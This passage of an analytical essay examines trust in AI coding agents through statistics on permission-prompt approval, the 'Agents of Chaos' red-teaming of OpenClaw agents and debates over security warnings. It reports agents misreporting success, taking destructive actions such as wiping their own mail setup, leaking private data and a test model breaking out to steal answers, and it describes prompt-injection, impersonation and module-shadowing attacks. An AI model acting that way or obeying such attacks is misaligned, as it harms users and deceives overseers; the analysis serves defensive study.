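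Self-copying instructions exist too. Willison reports that the researcher Håkon Måløy found a way to hide them in a document so that Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, would copy them into the next document it helped write. Måløy told Microsoft about this and gave it 144 days to respond before publishing.

*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the most dramatic event of the year, in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. No outsider had planted instructions for it, and OpenAI had switched off the model's guardrails for the test. None of these events matches Willison's forecast that planted instructions would turn ordinary developers' agents against them on a large scale. Someone could call the forecast correct by reading it loosely,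 as a prediction of a spectacular security failure involving an agent.

His earlier failed predictions are weaker evidence against him than they look. If the chance of such an attack in any half-year were one in five, four half-years in a row would still pass without one about 41% of the time (0.8^4). A quiet record does make a very high risk less likely, and a longer record is stronger evidence. The same is true of a developer's own uneventful sessions.

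### What a clean record can show

Suppose that one coding session in 1,000 causes harm, and that every session carries the same independent risk. A user with 200 sessions has this chance of seeing no harm:

(1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 0.82.

If 100,000 people each ran 200 sessions with an agent, and one session in 1,000 was harmful, about 20,000 of the 20 million sessions would be harmful. Around 18,000 users would have experienced at least one. The other 82,000 could truthfully tell their colleagues that they had used the agent for months without a problem.

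People can easily fail to notice some kinds of harm, such as theft. If users noticed only one harmful session in ten, the chance that a user would notice no harm in 200 sessions would rise to 98%. Trusting the agent would then be a natural conclusion from experience, even for users who aren't optimistic by temperament, though each user's experience is a very small sample of all sessions.

Statisticians have a quick way to work out what a clean record allows someone to conclude, called the rule of three. If the true risk per session is p, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit of a 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

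(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 200 clean sessions, the upper bound is therefore 3/200, or 1.5%, which is fifteen times the one-in-1,000 risk in the example. A user would need about 3,000 clean sessions to lower the bound to that risk. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the same rule, that record was compatible with a risk as high as one in eight.

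A company can reach 3,000 sessions quickly by pooling records from all its developers, though the records are only useful if someone notices and reports the failures. The rule also assumes that the next session will resemble the earlier ones. Builders who come to trust an agent tend to give it larger tasks and more access. They may build up a clean record while the agent fixes small bugs in a test project, then rely on that record when they connect it to a live database. Challenger's last launch similarly took place in colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch.

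### When someone else picks the moment

The rule of three applies even less to attacks, because an attacker's attempts aren't random trials. In an experiment Willison describes, Fernando Irarrázaval set up a test copy of the personal agent OpenClaw and invited the public to make it leak a secret by sending it email. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. After 6,000 attempts, $500 in model costs and a suspended Google account, nobody had obtained the secret.

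The rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3/6,000, or one in 2,000 attempts. At best, that estimate applies to emails like the ones those participants sent, and an attacker with a better method would send different ones. Willison was surprised by the result and took it as a sign that the laboratories' training was working, but he wrote that 6,000 failures gave "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated approach.

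The injection test that Anthropic commissioned in mid-2026 illustrates the same problem. Treating its 720 failed attempts as independent trials gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. Anthropic also notes that the testers had tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results.

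Rehberger's attack on auto mode, which reportedly succeeded 80% of the time, was outside that set. He got Claude Code to unpack an archive containing a malicious file with the same name as a standard Python module. He also got it to run code that loaded another standard module, which then loaded the malicious file. As Willison records, a commenter pointed out that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never obeyed instructions from a website. Both success rates can be correct because they apply to different attacks.

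Attacks also violate the assumption that harmful sessions occur independently. In the worked example, accidents cause 20,000 harmful sessions, spread over months of use. An attacker who finds a reliable method can try it against thousands of people on the same day. Until then, all of those people's records look excellent. An attacker may gain by waiting, because people are more willing to install a package after it has behaved well for a year.

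### How people answer permission prompts

A clean record would matter less if people kept checking the agent's actions as closely as they did at the start. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on whether they do. The figures all come from Claude Code, so they describe users of one coding agent, not developers who build agents for others.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full automatic approval, in which Claude acts without asking. Users with 750 sessions ran over 40% of theirs this way. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping, while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%.

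Part of the increase in automatic approval may have little to do with growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to set it up. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Users who had a bad experience early may have left before reaching that point.

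Other data suggest that people watch long tasks only lightly. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by the vendor Jellyfish Research, classed more than 80% of long-running turns as having little supervision.

By August 2026, Anthropic had published figures on permission prompts to justify making auto mode the default in place of manual approval. Users approved 97% of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a request to run shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

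As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow a whole programming language, such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so in practice allowing the language is about as broad as allowing any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

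Whether the 97% figure is a bad sign depends on what people were approving. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer should approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and contrasts the 3% rejection rate with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject. The comparison shows that the same group of people will push back when there is something worth discussing, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they miss, because a user may reject a safe plan just to get a different design.

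### A test with one dangerous command

To measure directly how often people miss a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, with permission prompts appearing as usual. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

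Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue, the habit of approving permission prompts without reading them after many harmless ones, would produce that decline. It is a small-scale version of the process Vaughan described, with each harmless prompt making the next one seem less worth reading. The decline could also reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Unless the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

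The early result is more surprising, because about 83% of testers missed the command before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work. They may also have cared less than they would have at home, because nothing of their own was at risk and approving a command in a test environment can be reasonable. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. It's hard to say which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a rough guide to what a developer would catch on a real project.

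### Complacency, better judgment or a bad prompt

One reading of all this is that people become complacent and stop looking because nothing has gone wrong. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that reading, as does the spread of rules that allow any Python program to run. So does Willison, who kept running agents with few restrictions while predicting a disaster. The engineers Vaughan studied also knew about the damaged rings and got used to them, and the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* who knew of incidents were no more careful than the rest.

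Anthropic favors the explanation that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and approving every step is a poor way to achieve that. Software suits this approach because people can test and review the result before releasing it.

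There are good reasons for trusting agents more than people did in 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison says that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first model that usually got things right when he used it with Claude Code, which until then had needed too much correction for him to use daily. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An engineer who kept checking every command through those months would have spent a lot of time on an agent that needed less and less correction.

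Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic points out that the growth was smooth, without the jumps one would expect at each new release if better models were the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were gradually coming to trust the tool, but also that they were attempting more ambitious work and that the product was improving.

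The reasons people gave for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's case, at least on security. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, but most of these people seem to have been managing the quality and pace of the work. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

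Watching an agent and interrupting it works reasonably well against a bad edit but much less well against theft. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is long enough for an agent to send a password to a stranger. A change of strategy that makes sense for the risks a builder can see may leave the builder more exposed to prompt injection.

The third possibility is that the prompt is a bad safeguard and people are right to give it little attention. Anthropic says that a developer may face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from prompts, often in the middle of other work. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous and each took ten seconds to read carefully, a developer would spend about 28 hours reading for every dangerous command, and might still misjudge it. Most employers wouldn't want their staff to spend time that way.

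This explanation best fits the early results of the test, because most testers missed the command before fatigue had much time to develop. It also helps explain why people reject plans so much more often. Users see plans rarely, in plain language, and when they have an opinion about what should happen next. Gusto, a payroll software company that uses Claude Code, told Anthropic that prompt fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards turning off the checks altogether. The safeguard was leading people to a less safe setting, although this account comes from a satisfied customer in an announcement for the alternative.

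Anthropic names the sandbox and bypass mode as the two ways out of approval fatigue, but they are not equally safe. A developer who moves the agent into a sandbox without any credentials before turning off the prompts has replaced a weak safeguard with a stronger one. A developer who uses bypass mode on an everyday laptop, with a database password in the next folder, has given up the prompts without replacing them. The 25% of sessions that begin in bypass mode come from both kinds of developer, and the proportion who had set up a sandbox first would be better evidence about complacency than the approval rate.

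## Why some warnings are dismissed as fearmongering

Builders who have never had trouble with an agent still hear about the dangers from security researchers, journalists, vendors and strangers on forums. Nobody has time to check every warning, and some are exaggerated. Calling a warning fearmongering may be a fair judgment of its source or a way to avoid thinking about the risk. A dispute in early 2026 over OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, shows how hard it can be to tell the difference.

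### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. It could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files that held its own instructions. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but other people could also send it requests.

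Several of the worst failures involved an agent called Ash. Shapira, who did not own Ash, gave it a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered the drastic option of wiping its own email setup. After she approved this twice, Ash did it and reported success. The owner had to reinstall the software, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

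Another researcher complained to Ash about a lost email and said that time was running out. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, then the contents of nine that had nothing to do with him. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from its owner's mail. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis supplied it with the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details unredacted.

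Impersonating the owner of Ash, an AI agent, took very little skill. An attacker changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed the trick in the channel where they had already been talking, because changing a display name does not change a user's Discord ID. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and let the attacker reassign administrator access.

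In the most elaborate attack, a researcher invited Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When the researcher reminded Ash to check the date, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

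Many attacks failed. One researcher tried to get Ash to post a fake system announcement with encoded instructions that told other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. Ash decoded the text and refused to post it. It refused more than 14 variations, including instructions placed in an image or between official-looking tags. Ash also refused to forge an email's sender, despite flattery and assurances that nobody would be hurt. Jarvis had already leaked the bank account number but refused to alter it in the stored email. The agents Doug and Mira rejected a message from someone claiming to be their real owner, who said an impostor had taken over his accounts. They then confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen.

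Ash refused to spread instructions that looked like an attack but passed on harmful ones in a document it had helped write. The agents seem to have been better at spotting suspicious text than at working out who had the right to give them orders.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether such failures could happen, so they didn't estimate how often they do. They did not record every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The paper and the study's website, Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, also disagree on at least one detail. The paper describes two agents that kept a conversation going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, while the website puts its length at about an hour. The paper shows builders that these attacks can work, but not how worried to be about any one of them.

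### The complaint about the setup

In *State of the Claw*, a talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference, Peter Steinberger (2026), who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, objected to demonstrations that ignore OpenClaw's security recommendations or deliberately expand an agent's privileges. He recommends that a personal agent take instructions only from its owner, that an agent in a group chat run in a sandbox, and that a team's agent hold only information the whole team may see. He argued that people who evaluate an agent's security should disclose the configuration they tested.

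The notes in *Peter Steinberger — State of the Claw* identify *Agents of Chaos* as a target of this criticism. A machine-written summary of the talk, *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, reports a sharper accusation that the researchers ran the agents in a "sudo mode", with maximum power, and left this out to make the story more dramatic.

That accusation is about half right. The original paper, dated 23 February, disclosed that the agents had unrestricted shell access, that some had administrator rights, and that nothing limited their use of tools. But its description of the setup did not mention that these choices went against OpenClaw's defaults and security advice. It also said the exercise matched situations that publicly deployed agents "will inevitably face". Someone who had never used OpenClaw could easily have taken the results as normal for the product.

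In a later version, Shapira and colleagues say that the agents' permissions differed from the defaults and that OpenClaw is not meant for multiple users. They call their system "homebrewed". It was safer than an ordinary installation in one respect, because each agent ran on an isolated machine and could not reach its owner's personal files.

Following the recommendations would have prevented many of the failures. If Ash had accepted instructions only from its owner, it would not have acted on a stranger's request for 124 emails or proposal for a constitution. The software would have to enforce that rule by checking the sender's fixed ID, because the model accepted a display name as proof of identity.

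Other failures had little to do with who was asking. An owner who told Ash to delete an email might have received the same false report of success. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file, it started two background scripts that had no way to stop, then announced "Setup Complete!" There is no obvious reason it would have done better for its owner. Shapira also disabled an email server by sending about ten messages with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, which anyone who knows an agent's address could do.

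Email also complicates the recommendations. An agent that manages its owner's inbox has to read messages from strangers, so the model must distinguish messages it should summarize from instructions it should follow. Steinberger said that stronger models have become better at this when the software clearly labels the material as untrusted. He accepted that an attacker with repeated, unrestricted contact with an agent could still find a way to manipulate it, and he was more worried about small models with little training against such attacks.

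The usual answer to Steinberger is that real users ignore the recommendations too. Claw Times, a site that covers OpenClaw, said the study's setup was closer than the recommended one to the way many people run the software, but it gave no figures. Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage* adds that nothing technical prevents an agent from communicating with several people, though OpenClaw's guidelines call this insecure. Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access*, written under the project's earlier name, however, credits the maintainers with thorough documentation. It also credits them with making the gateway, the program that receives commands, accept only local connections by default and require a token.

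None of these sources reports how many people let others talk to their agents, a figure that would settle the argument. *Agents of Chaos* describes a rare mistake if one installation in a thousand is set up this way, but if one in five is, the recommendations protect far fewer people than Steinberger assumes.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. OpenClaw's documentation warned that an agent is unsafe among people its owner doesn't trust, and Shapira and colleagues showed in detail what goes wrong there. They disagree mostly about who should prevent it. Steinberger puts much of the responsibility on the user, who has to understand what the agent can do. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the owner, the person who made the request, the framework's developers or the model's provider should be held responsible for the damage.

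The study would have been much more useful to builders if the same twenty researchers had also attacked a second set of agents, configured as Steinberger recommends. He would have found it hard to dismiss any attack that still worked, and builders would have learned how much protection his recommendations give.

### A thousand advisories in ten weeks

Steinberger had a practical reason to be impatient with warnings. In his talk, he said that OpenClaw had received 1,142 security advisories, or notices of possible vulnerabilities, in roughly ten weeks, about 16.6 a day. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth* includes his comparison with the Linux kernel, which he said received eight or nine a day. Reporters had marked 99 of OpenClaw's advisories as critical. The project had published about 469 and closed 60%.

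The organiser's summary of the talk doesn't explain what "closed" means, so the 60% of warnings that were closed were not necessarily false. A maintainer may close a report because it is wrong, because somebody else already sent it, because it falls outside the project's responsibility, or because the problem is fixed. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth* nevertheless treats the closed warnings as false and calls them "slop", the usual word for careless AI-generated material.

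The arithmetic doesn't settle what "closed" means either. The 469 published advisories are 41% of the total. GitHub, which hosts the project, treats "published" and "closed" as separate statuses. If Steinberger did too, the two groups add up to about 101% (his figures were rounded), which would mean that the maintainers had finished with practically every report. That would be surprising in a project that was struggling to keep up. If "closed" instead included the published reports, the maintainers had closed about 685 in total, of which they hadn't published about 216, or 19% of all reports.

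The share of rejected or duplicate reports could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths. Either way, maintainers normally publish an advisory because they accept that the flaw exists, so about two in five reports were probably genuine, which is a high proportion for reports described as a flood of false alarms.

Steinberger's stronger complaint was that a flaw can get a high severity score even when an attack is unlikely in practice. Security researchers commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS. One report with the maximum score described how a device with limited permissions could gain more. According to Steinberger, hardly anyone used limited permissions, because most people who could reach the gateway already had full access. Another warning, about attackers running code remotely, depended on users exposing a secret token in a way that the recommended setup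 avoids.

Steinberger took some threats seriously, including a harmful package with a name like OpenClaw's and a compromised software library that reached the project through its Slack or Microsoft Teams connections. He also described testing NemoClaw, Nvidia's security layer for OpenClaw, with an OpenAI tool that looks for vulnerabilities. The tool quickly found several ways out of the sandbox. This is evidence against assuming that an AI-generated report is wrong, since the AI found real holes in a security product.

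His rule of thumb, according to the notes on the talk, was that the more loudly a reporter insists a report is critical, the more likely it is to be slop. This may well be true of the reports he receives, since people who want attention have a reason to exaggerate. But the rule is risky because an honest reporter who finds a disastrous flaw will call it critical too. The project could test the rule by checking whether it publishes a smaller share of the advisories marked critical than of the rest.

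Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports to curl were AI slop. By early July, only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more, which is at least 1.5 person-hours per report, or 30 for every real vulnerability. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

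A simple calculation shows when it is reasonable to discount a warning. Suppose that checking a report costs c, that a genuine one prevents a loss of L, and that the chance of a report being genuine is p. Checking is worthwhile, on average, when

p × L > c.

About 5% of the reports curl received were genuine, so checking reports was worthwhile only if a genuine one prevented a loss at least 20 times the effort of checking a single report. At OpenClaw, the share was at least 41% if all the published advisories were genuine, so the loss only had to be about 2.4 times the effort. Stenberg, at curl, therefore had much more reason than Steinberger, at OpenClaw, to doubt the next report, though a serious flaw in either program could justify checking hundreds of reports.

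Maintainers, often volunteers, spend their time checking reports, while most of the losses from missed problems fall on users. A maintainer who considers only their own time will reject too many reports, even if they know exactly how many are real. As with the earlier incentive explanation, this can happen without any optimism on the maintainer's part.

AI-written reports have also improved, so people can go on discounting them after the reason for doing so has gone. In September 2025 Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of problems found with AI tools. Stenberg publicly praised the list and made more than 20 fixes because of it, mostly for small bugs. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports a far larger example from 2026, in which Anthropic used its Mythos model to search other people's software. More than 1,500 of the critical bugs it found had been confirmed as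 real, and almost 100, or about one in 15, had patches. Judging by these figures, maintainers would probably have more work than they could manage even if every report were accurate, though those who are overwhelmed might prefer to believe that most reports are slop.

### An argument on Hacker News

On 3 April 2026, the Hacker News user kykeonaut started a thread titled *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, linking to the flaw's entry in the US government's database. Much of the discussion concerned a Reddit post that told OpenClaw users they had probably been hacked. According to the post, more than 135,000 installations were exposed to the internet, 63% of them with no authentication.

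Steinberger joined in to explain the flaw. An earlier fix had added a check on whether a person was allowed to approve new permissions to one route into a function, but a second route did not pass on the information the check needed, and the software allowed requests when that information was missing. Someone who could already send commands to an OpenClaw installation could therefore make themselves an administrator. He wrote that a stranger on Telegram could not do this because the default settings block unknown senders. He called the practical risk "very low", especially for an agent with one user.

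Several others also thought the risk was exaggerated. One commenter tried to verify the Reddit figures and couldn't find a source for any of them. Even if they were right, 63% of 135,000 is about 85,000, or 17% of the 500,000 installations another commenter mentioned, so most users would not have been exposed to that attack, let alone hacked. The user DrewADesign thought alerting people who might not realize they should follow security notices was more important than avoiding hyperbole in a headline. Another user, codechicago277, considered it "insane" to run OpenClaw in its current state, but replied that "crying wolf" would lead those same people to take later warnings less seriously.

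That exchange is a disagreement about how to warn people. A dramatic headline may reach someone who never reads security notices, but the 80% or so who find that nothing has happened to them may ignore the next warning. Codechicago277 was defending ordinary caution while complaining about exaggeration, so such complaints do not necessarily come from optimists.

Some commenters blamed the user. One thought that anyone who didn't know which network connections the program accepted and trusted their router to protect them probably shouldn't be using OpenClaw. Another called it "uber-dumb" to run an unprotected copy. But beginners may not have chosen their own configuration. When one commenter said that OpenClaw was hard to run without authentication, another, bootsmann, replied that many people ask a chatbot to set it up, and that the chatbot tends to remove safety features that get in the way.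 Neither offered evidence beyond their own impression.

Others thought the benefits were worth the danger. Leomuck compared running OpenClaw to repairing your own car, which you may enjoy and make some progress with, but which is risky if you know nothing about brakes. Another user, butlike, pointed out that a car with bad brakes can kill somebody else. An agent can also harm other people if it holds their messages or if an attacker can use it to reach other machines.

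Several OpenClaw enthusiasts had thought about the risk and limited it. One used the agent to find public meetings in San Francisco and reserve places at a gym. He assumed that someone could take it over at any time, but he ran it on a separate machine in the cloud where it couldn't do much harm. Another admitted he was "probably" at risk from malware, kept his agent away from anything he cared about, and thought people who let an agent read their email were crazy.

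The benefits argument rests on more than enthusiasm. Steinberger described the lethal trifecta (access to private data, untrusted content and the outside world) as a trade-off built into any powerful agent, since the same access lets it do useful work. A maintainer of GitHub's MCP server, which connects agents to code repositories, has made the same argument. A customer service agent, for example, has to read customers' messages, look up their accounts and reply. This explains why builders are reluctant to remove any of the three, but it doesn't show that an agent needs all three for every task. An agent can read bug reports in one session and handle passwords in another.

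Commenters on both sides questioned motives. One noticed that the Reddit poster's other posts were mostly advertisements for AI projects, and suspected that moderators had removed this one as spam. Another said Steinberger had "a vested interest" in protecting his own reputation and OpenAI's. Both suspicions are fair, but neither affects whether the flaw was real, and Steinberger himself had confirmed that it was. Snyk sells security products and has an obvious interest in making agents look dangerous, yet it praised OpenClaw's precautions in its article.

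These comments show what kinds of argument people make, but not how common each one is. One defender of OpenClaw wrote about ten of the comments, and the moderators had moved a group of personal attacks on Steinberger out of the main discussion. People with calm opinions may have read the thread without posting.

### Liking the tool and belonging to a side

One theory from psychology, the affect heuristic, may explain why some people reject a warning before weighing it. Under this theory, people use their general feeling about something as a shortcut for judging it. If they like a technology, they tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, although powerful things are often both useful and dangerous.

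Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, people who had to answer quickly were more likely to rate an activity as either beneficial and safe or useless and dangerous, apparently because having less time to think made them rely more on feeling. In another, participants read about only the benefits or only the risks of a technology such as nuclear power, and their opinion of the other often changed as well. For example, reading that nuclear power was useful could make it seem safer.

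An agent that saves its user an hour a day could have the same effect. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth* recounts a talk by Steinberger in which a person who finds AI scary tries OpenClaw and "suddenly it's fun". He was arguing for letting people experiment, and playing with an agent does teach them something about what it can do. But they learn almost nothing from an enjoyable afternoon about whether a stranger can steal their email, so if they come away less worried about theft, the affect heuristic is a likely reason.

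The affect heuristic fits some builders badly. It predicts that people who rate a technology's benefits as high will rate its risks as low, but Steinberger rates both as high when he says that the same capabilities make an agent valuable and dangerous. The two Hacker News users who expected to be hacked did the same, as did Willison when he described his enthusiasm and his worry to the Claude Code audience. The heuristic may better explain the views of people who have only just discovered agents, or snap reactions to a headline. A researcher could test that by telling some developers how much time an agent saves, telling others nothing, and then asking both groups about the danger of prompt injection.

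Cultural cognition is a theory, associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, that people adjust their beliefs about risk to match the values of the groups they belong to. People can lose friends or standing by disagreeing with their group, but being wrong about nuclear waste usually does them no personal harm. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman showed people a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and asked whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. Participants were more likely to say yes when the scientist's position on climate change, nuclear waste or handguns fit their cultural outlook.

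In the Hacker News thread, defenders of OpenClaw dismissed critics as people with "no first hand knowledge", and a critic asked a sceptic whether he was a fan of the project, adding "I'll bet you are". When someone compared asking about OpenClaw with asking heroin users about heroin, an OpenClaw user replied that this was exactly why they had "zero interest in engaging". By that point, which side people were on probably mattered more than the details of the vulnerability.

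The comparison has limits. Kahan and colleagues measured broad outlooks, such as whether people favour hierarchy or equality, and nobody has shown that builders share one. Unlike Kahan's participants, people who use OpenClaw have a direct stake in the answer, because a false belief about their own agent could cost them money. It is also reasonable to ask whether a critic has used the software, or whether a defender works for a company that benefits from it. Cultural cognition would be the better explanation if people asked these questions only about claims they disliked.

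### GPT-2 and the charge of regulatory capture

Builders may also be tired of larger warnings about AI. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonation and spam. Many machine learning researchers ridiculed the decision. Some accused the company of seeking publicity, and others complained that nobody could check its claims without the model. Two computer science graduates released their own version in August, and OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

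People have since cited the story as an example of AI companies crying wolf, but a few quiet months after a staged release do not show that the original concern was foolish. OpenAI warned of cheap, plausible text in large quantities, which also describes the reports that wore out Stenberg's team six years later, though much better models probably wrote them. But OpenAI's warning was about GPT-2 itself, and the critics were largely right that this model would not do much damage.

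In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means encouraging rules that a company can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't. An AI lab that warns of catastrophe and proposes regulation does have a commercial interest in the result, so the suspicion is worth considering. That interest doesn't show that the warning is false, since a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary.

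Someone who dismisses talk of extinction as marketing may plausibly dismiss warnings about prompt injection too, since the same companies talk about both and both kinds of warning can be called fearmongering. But there appears to be no direct evidence that this happens. The objections in the OpenClaw dispute were mostly specific: the agents were misconfigured, the figures had no source, or the attacker would already need access. Someone who had never heard of GPT-2 could reasonably have raised any of them. Steinberger, who complained about alarmist reports, also accepted help from Nvidia's engineers in hardening the code.

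Ordinary security warnings have an advantage over predictions of catastrophe, because a maintainer can often check them without trusting the sender, for example by following a report's instructions for triggering a flaw. The patches for bugs that Mythos found suggest that some people were willing to act on a report from Anthropic, whatever they thought of the company's views on regulation.

Warnings about future attacks on agents are harder to check than a bug report with working code. Nobody could reproduce the disaster that Willison predicted for 2026, so a builder who hears such a forecast has to rely partly on the forecaster's reputation and motives. If distrust of extinction warnings spreads to other warnings, it would probably affect forecasts like his first. An experiment could test whether distrust spreads this way by showing developers the same warning, attributed either to an independent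 researcher or to a laboratory known for warning about extinction, and recording whether they changed their agent's settings afterwards.

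## How fast release sets an agent's default permissions

Most people who install an agent start with the permissions its developer chose, possibly for a very different situation. Peter Steinberger first wrote OpenClaw, the agent in the *Agents of Chaos* dispute, for his own Mac. Three months later, tens of thousands of copies were reachable from the internet, and each was still designed for a single, trusted owner.

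### Written for one owner

Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. *Introducing OpenClaw* says it started as "WhatsApp Relay". Willison dates the later names from the project's code history: Clawdbot by early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The owner could text the agent from a phone to have it do work on the computer at home, so it had to run commands and change files with nobody at the keyboard.

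OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), the project's guide as it stood on 12 January, shows how small the original audience was. It ranks whom to trust, starting with "Owner (Peter)", followed by the agent, friends on an approved list, and strangers. "Mario asking for find ~" comes last. The command "find ~" lists everything in the owner's home folder. On the first day, a friendly tester had asked the agent for that list, and the agent had posted it in a group chat.

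Under the rules in that guide, an unknown person who messaged the agent received a pairing code, and the agent ignored them until the owner approved the code. Steinberger also advised readers to assume that someone could manipulate the model, and to limit the damage in advance. An earlier rule was much weaker. According to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a blog post hostile to the project, the public Discord bot's first access control was an instruction in its prompt to listen only to its creator.

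The bigger weakness was in the gateway, which required a login only if the user had set one up. By 12 January the setup wizard created a token automatically, but anyone who skipped the wizard or removed the token left the gateway open to every program on the same machine. Many people would accept that risk on a computer that only one person uses.

Many owners who wanted to reach the agent from elsewhere put a reverse proxy in front of it, a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to software on the same machine. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) explains that the gateway trusted local connections. Behind a proxy, every connection appeared local, so the gateway treated strangers as the owner. A stranger could then request the configuration file, which held passwords and keys in plain text, and the owner's full conversation history with the agent.

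### Counting the exposed control panels

MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks, dates the first public discovery to 25 January, when a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the open internet. Krebs on Security (2026) describes similar findings by Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, who warned that an intruder could read months of private messages and change what the owner saw. O'Reilly also reported the proxy flaw, and on 26 January the maintainers fixed it and removed the option of running the gateway without a login.

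By 30 January, more than 100,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project, and it had drawn two million visitors in a week. Security firms began scanning the internet for its control panels. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Censys, 2026) and *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, which Cruz wrote for the firm Bitsight, give their own counts. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports a count by SecurityScorecard. Claw Times and longform.social (2026) give two more figures second-hand.

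| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations found |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | over 30,000 |
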